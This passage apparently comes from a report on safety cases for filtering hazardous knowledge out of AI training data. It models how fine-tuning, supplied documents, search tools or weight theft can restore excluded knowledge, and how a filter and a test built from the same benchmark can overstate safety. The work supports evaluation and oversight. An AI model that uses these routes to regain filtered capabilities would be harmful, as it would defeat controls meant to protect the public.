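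The formula assumes that the routes are independent, which is probably false. Without that assumption, the total can be anywhere from the largest of the three probabilities to their sum, capped at 1. For the filtered model, that range is 0.4 to 0.8. A more capable model probably retains more from training, learns faster from fine-tuning and makes better use of documents, so the routes are likely to be open in the same cases. Both the true total and the benefit of filtering would then be lower than the formula gives. If the routes overlap completely, the filter cuts the total only from 0.5 to 0.4.

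Another kind of dependence makes exclusion look better than it is. In the example, the filter removes the knowledge in 40 cases out of 100. In all of these, the model would have learned the subject from the missing documents, so fine-tuning on them should work unusually well. If it works in 80% of these cases and in 30% of the others, the total after filtering is 0.74 instead of 0.62, and most of the benefit is lost.

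A developer can avoid this mistake by estimating f on the filtered model. If f is the probability that fine-tuning works *when the weights lack the knowledge*, and r is the probability that documents are enough *when both other routes fail*, the formula is exact even if the routes aren't independent. In the example, f would be 0.52.

### Adding a passed test

This example again assumes that the other two routes are closed, and adds a closed-book test that detects the knowledge 80% of the time and has no false positives. If 50 of 100 unfiltered models have the knowledge, the test detects it in 40. Of the 60 that pass, 10 have the knowledge, so a model that passes still has a 17% chance of being dangerous.

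In this example, only 10 of 100 filtered models have the hazardous knowledge, and the test detects 8 of them. Of the 92 models that pass, 2 have the knowledge, or about 2%. With exclusion alone, the figure would be 10%, so here the two kinds of evidence together are much stronger than either one alone.

Whether 2% is low enough depends on the rest of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during a deployment window, which is the period a safety case covers. If there is a 17% chance that the model holds the knowledge, the developer has to show that a model with the knowledge would lead to a catastrophe no more than 0.6% of the time. At 2%, that limit rises to about 4.6%. Exclusion therefore makes the limit nearly eight times higher, but the developer still has to show that the model would stay within it.

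A closed-book test examines only one route. For the company with fine-tuning and search, the total falls only from 0.62 to 0.59 if the model passes. If the company also runs equally good tests of fine-tuning and of supplied documents, and the model passes all three, the total falls to 0.20. The same results without exclusion would give a total of 0.32.

### When the filter and the test share a source

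The 2% figure assumes that the test catches 80% of the dangerous models that remain after filtering. If it catches only 30%, it finds 3 of the 10. Of the 97 models that pass, 7 then hold the knowledge, so the remaining probability is 7%.

*Deep Ignorance* shows how this could happen. O'Brien and colleagues took the filter's keywords, the fine-tuning data and the open-book questions from the WMDP-Bio forget set, and tested the models on WMDP-Bio. The filter and the evidence on all three routes therefore depend on one collection of papers. The researchers write that it is hard to decide where acceptable behaviour ends in real deployments, and that they took performance on the existing benchmark as their target.

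If the collection omits a dangerous subject, the filter and the test may both miss it. The following table shows the effect for 100 models, assuming that the test detects all knowledge the collection covers and none outside it.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Models with dangerous knowledge that the collection covers | 40 | 3 |
| Models with dangerous knowledge only outside the collection | 10 | 7 |
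| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | 40 of 50 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Dangerous models among those that pass | 10 of 60 (17%) | 7 of 97 (7%) |

The test is the same in both columns, but it does worse on the filtered models because the filter has already dealt with most of the cases the test can catch. A developer who measures a test's detection rate on unfiltered models therefore can't assume the same rate for filtered ones. In the extreme case, the filter removes everything the collection covers and nothing else. The test then catches none of the 10 dangerous models that remain, so passing it provides no evidence that a model is safe.

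The models in *Deep Ignorance* are probably not that extreme. The keyword list includes general words such as "pathogen", so the filter must have caught many documents on subjects that the benchmark doesn't cover. But nobody has measured how many, and the difference between 2% and 7% depends on that number.

Researchers could measure the detection rate on a harmless subject such as medicine. One team would write the hazard criterion, and another team, without seeing it, would write the test. A third team would then read a large sample of the documents left after filtering, list the medical topics that the filter missed, and count how many of them the test covers. That share is a rough estimate of the detection rate to use in the calculation.

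### What safety engineers know about two-legged arguments

Safety engineers were combining overlapping evidence long before language models existed. In a multi-legged argument, two or more lines of evidence, called legs, support the same claim. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs for a claim about how often its protection software might fail when needed. One leg used process evidence and the other used product evidence, much as a developer might combine a training record with capability tests.

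Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to calculate how much confidence the extra leg adds. In one example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and, if its assumptions are true, a 10% chance that its evidence misleads. If a false assumption always makes the claim false, one leg leaves a doubt of 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, so confidence is 81%.

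Adding a similar leg raises confidence only to the extent that the two legs' assumptions fail separately. If there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. If the chance is 5%, confidence rises to 85.5%. If it is 10%, the assumptions always fail together and confidence stays at 81%.

Another of their examples is closer to a safety case about exclusion because it combines a mathematical proof with a statistical test. The proof alone gives 90% confidence, with all the doubt coming from its assumptions, and the test alone gives 81%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions fail independently. By the same formula, they would give only 90%, the same as the proof alone, if the assumptions always failed together.

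An exclusion claim is a weaker leg than the software proof in this example. The proof assumes that the written specification describes what the engineers want. An exclusion claim assumes that the hazard criterion describes what is dangerous and that the model can't infer the excluded facts from the remaining documents. A regulator would have good reason to put less than 90% confidence in those assumptions.

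Bloomfield and Littlewood also explain why more of the same evidence has limited value. In one example, a test leaves a 1% doubt if its assumptions are true. A 1% doubt about the assumptions brings the total to about 2%, and further testing can't bring it below 1%. Similarly, adding a thousand questions on topics already in WMDP-Bio can't rule out that the benchmark omits a dangerous topic.

Two lines of argument in a safety case are probably never fully independent. If engineers discover that an assumption behind one is false, they understand the system less well than they thought, and they should also trust the assumptions behind the other less. Likewise, a developer who finds that the filter missed a whole area of dangerous biology should worry that the people who wrote the test for hazardous knowledge missed it too.

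Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a network of linked probabilities to study how two lines of evidence combine. They modelled a program that engineers verify against a specification and also test with an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. Mistakes in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together. In one calculation, verification alone left a doubt of 12%, testing alone 7.4% and both together 6.2%. With more optimistic values, each alone left a doubt of 12% and both together 4.5%.

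Littlewood and Wright also found that favorable evidence can reduce confidence. In one case, confidence was 99.96% after successful testing but only 96.7% once a successful verification was added. A program can pass verification because it is correct or because the specification is wrong, and with these numbers the success made a wrong specification more likely. They concede that some of the values are probably unrealistic, but the same effect is easy to imagine with a filter. If a classifier reads 500 million web documents and flags none as hazardous, the most likely explanation is that the classifier is broken.

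*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats each leg of an argument as removing some of the reasons for doubting a claim. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubts multiply, so legs of 95% and 90% together give 99.5%. If one leg removes only doubts that the other also removes, it adds nothing. The paper then multiplies the combined confidence by the confidence that the legs are different enough. If that is 90%, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is less than the 95% leg gives alone. A developer who relies on exclusion therefore has to argue explicitly that the test removes doubts that the filter doesn't.

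### Where exclusion belongs in the argument

A developer can lose the benefit of combining two kinds of evidence by structuring the safety case badly. If the case treats "the developer excluded the documents" and "the model fails the tests" as separate conditions for safety, both must be true. Each is uncertain, so adding the exclusion claim lowers the calculated confidence. If the case instead uses them as separate evidence for the single claim "the weights lack the knowledge", adding the exclusion claim can raise confidence.

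Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how demanding the first arrangement is. They calculated confidence for the small part of the cyber inability template about noticing a new kind of attack and taking the system offline in time. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could reach that level, especially when the components are predictions about the future.

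Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends partly on the method. It treats every supporting claim as necessary and independent, so a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score. They suggest looking at arguments in which several different lines of evidence support one claim. The method came from Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend it for general use because it takes little account of how an argument is built.

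People also disagree about whether a safety case should contain such numbers. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that assessing risk properly requires quantifying confidence in the claims. Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious. They recall that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. But they also note that people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this contributed to the invasion's failure.

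For exclusion, the numbers seem most useful for comparing options. The same certificate is much stronger evidence for a closed model than for an open one across a wide range of plausible values, so a regulator can rely on that comparison much more safely than on an exact figure. The regulator shouldn't believe, for example, that a particular model has exactly a 2% chance of being dangerous.

### Three claims a developer could write

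The most ambitious claim is about the whole service:

> **Service claim.** Until date Y, nobody can use service V to get help with subject H at or above level L, whatever they type, paste or upload.

The safety case needs evidence on every route to the hazardous knowledge. For the weights, the developer needs the certificate, a comparison of two models that differ only in the filter, and a closed-book test by people who had no part in writing the hazard criterion. For supplied documents, it needs an open-book test of the service with its safeguards on. For fine-tuning, it has to show that customers can't train the model and that the weights are secure. Clymer and colleagues would treat these last two points as deployment assumptions, which the developer has to justify before making claims about the model itself.

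A developer who can't show all this can make a narrower claim about the model alone:

The weights claim is that the weights with fingerprint W do not contain enough knowledge of subject H to give help at or above level L without further training or outside documents. Separate safeguards cover further training and outside documents.

This claim needs the same evidence about the weights, but none about the other routes. Testers may fine-tune the model to answer willingly and in the right format, but must not teach it the subject. Without the claim's last sentence, a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about the service.

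The weakest claim only compares two models:

> **Comparison claim.** On test T, the model scores F on subject H, and an otherwise identical model trained on all the data scores U. The cheapest attack that closed the gap cost C. The developer does not claim that the model cannot give dangerous help.

The evidence is a pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, and a record of the attacks on the filtered one. If the developer can afford to train the pair only at a small scale, the claim should state the models' size. The comparison is evidence that filtering reduced the risk, but the developer needs other arguments to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Lee and colleagues note that inferring safety from a comparison with a baseline weakens the logical foundation of a safety argument, since it relies more on statistics and less on deduction.

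Different events void each claim:

| Event | Service claim | Weights claim | Comparison claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool, such as search | Void | Stands, but the separate safeguards need new evidence | Stands |
| The developer trains the model further | Void | Void | Void |
| Someone releases a derivative model | Doesn't cover the derivative | Doesn't cover the derivative | Doesn't cover the derivative |
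| Someone steals the weights | Stands only for the service; the risk assessment is void | Stands | Stands |
| Researchers publish a better way to elicit knowledge | Suspended until the developer repeats the tests | Suspended until the developer repeats the tests | C needs a new estimate |
| Someone finds a dangerous topic that the hazard criterion missed | Void | Void | Stands only for the topics that T covers |

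A void claim may become valid again after new tests, but the developer has to make a new case for it. A firm that builds on another company's model should limit its claim to one fixed version and require the supplier to give notice of changes, since the supplier may retrain the model.

Expiry conditions work only if someone watches for the events that trigger them. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval when new evidence undermines it. They compare extending the deployment window to renewing a nuclear licence. Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. For a claim about exclusion, the developer could name a person who must approve every new tool and training run, and who can suspend the service if the claim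 lapses.

### A closed model, a model with search and an open-weight model

The next table applies the calculation to three kinds of release. In each, the AI model has passed the closed-book test described earlier. The last column uses the 30% detection rate for a filter and a test that share a source.

| Release | f | r | No exclusion | Exclusion, separate test | Exclusion, overlapping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
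| Closed, without tools | 0.02 | 0.05 | 22% | 9% | 14% |
| Closed, with search | 0.02 | 0.4 | 51% | 42% | 45% |
| Open-weight, after a year | 0.72 | 0.6 | 91% | 89% | 90% |

For the closed model without tools, f allows for theft of the weights and r for hazardous text that users paste in. Exclusion cuts the total by more than half, and the closed model is the only one of the three releases for which the service claim is plausible. Most of the remaining 9% comes from pasted text and theft, so a better filter would hardly help, and the developer would gain more from improving its screening and security. An overlapping test raises the total to 14%, so it also matters who wrote the test.

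Adding search invalidates the service claim, so the developer has to rely on the weights claim instead. The total rises from 9% to 42% because users no longer have to find the missing documents themselves. If the developer screened search results and uploads well enough to reduce r to 0.1, the total would fall to 14%, and the weights claim would again be useful as one part of a safety case that relies mostly on screening.

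For the open-weight model, f is based on an assumed 10% chance each month that someone publishes a version with the knowledge restored. This makes f equal to 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, after one year and 92% after two. The weight of exclusion falls as f rises, from 0.4 on the day of release to 0.11 after a year and 0.03 after two. Filtering an open-weight model therefore mainly delays access to the knowledge, and the comparison claim is the only one the developer can honestly make for as long as people use the model.

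The time may be useful if the developer or a government uses it, for example, to prepare defences against expected misuse. But expiry conditions do little for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights when the claim lapses. A regulator deciding on an open release should therefore use the value that f will probably reach during the model's useful life, even if nobody has restored the knowledge by the day of the decision.
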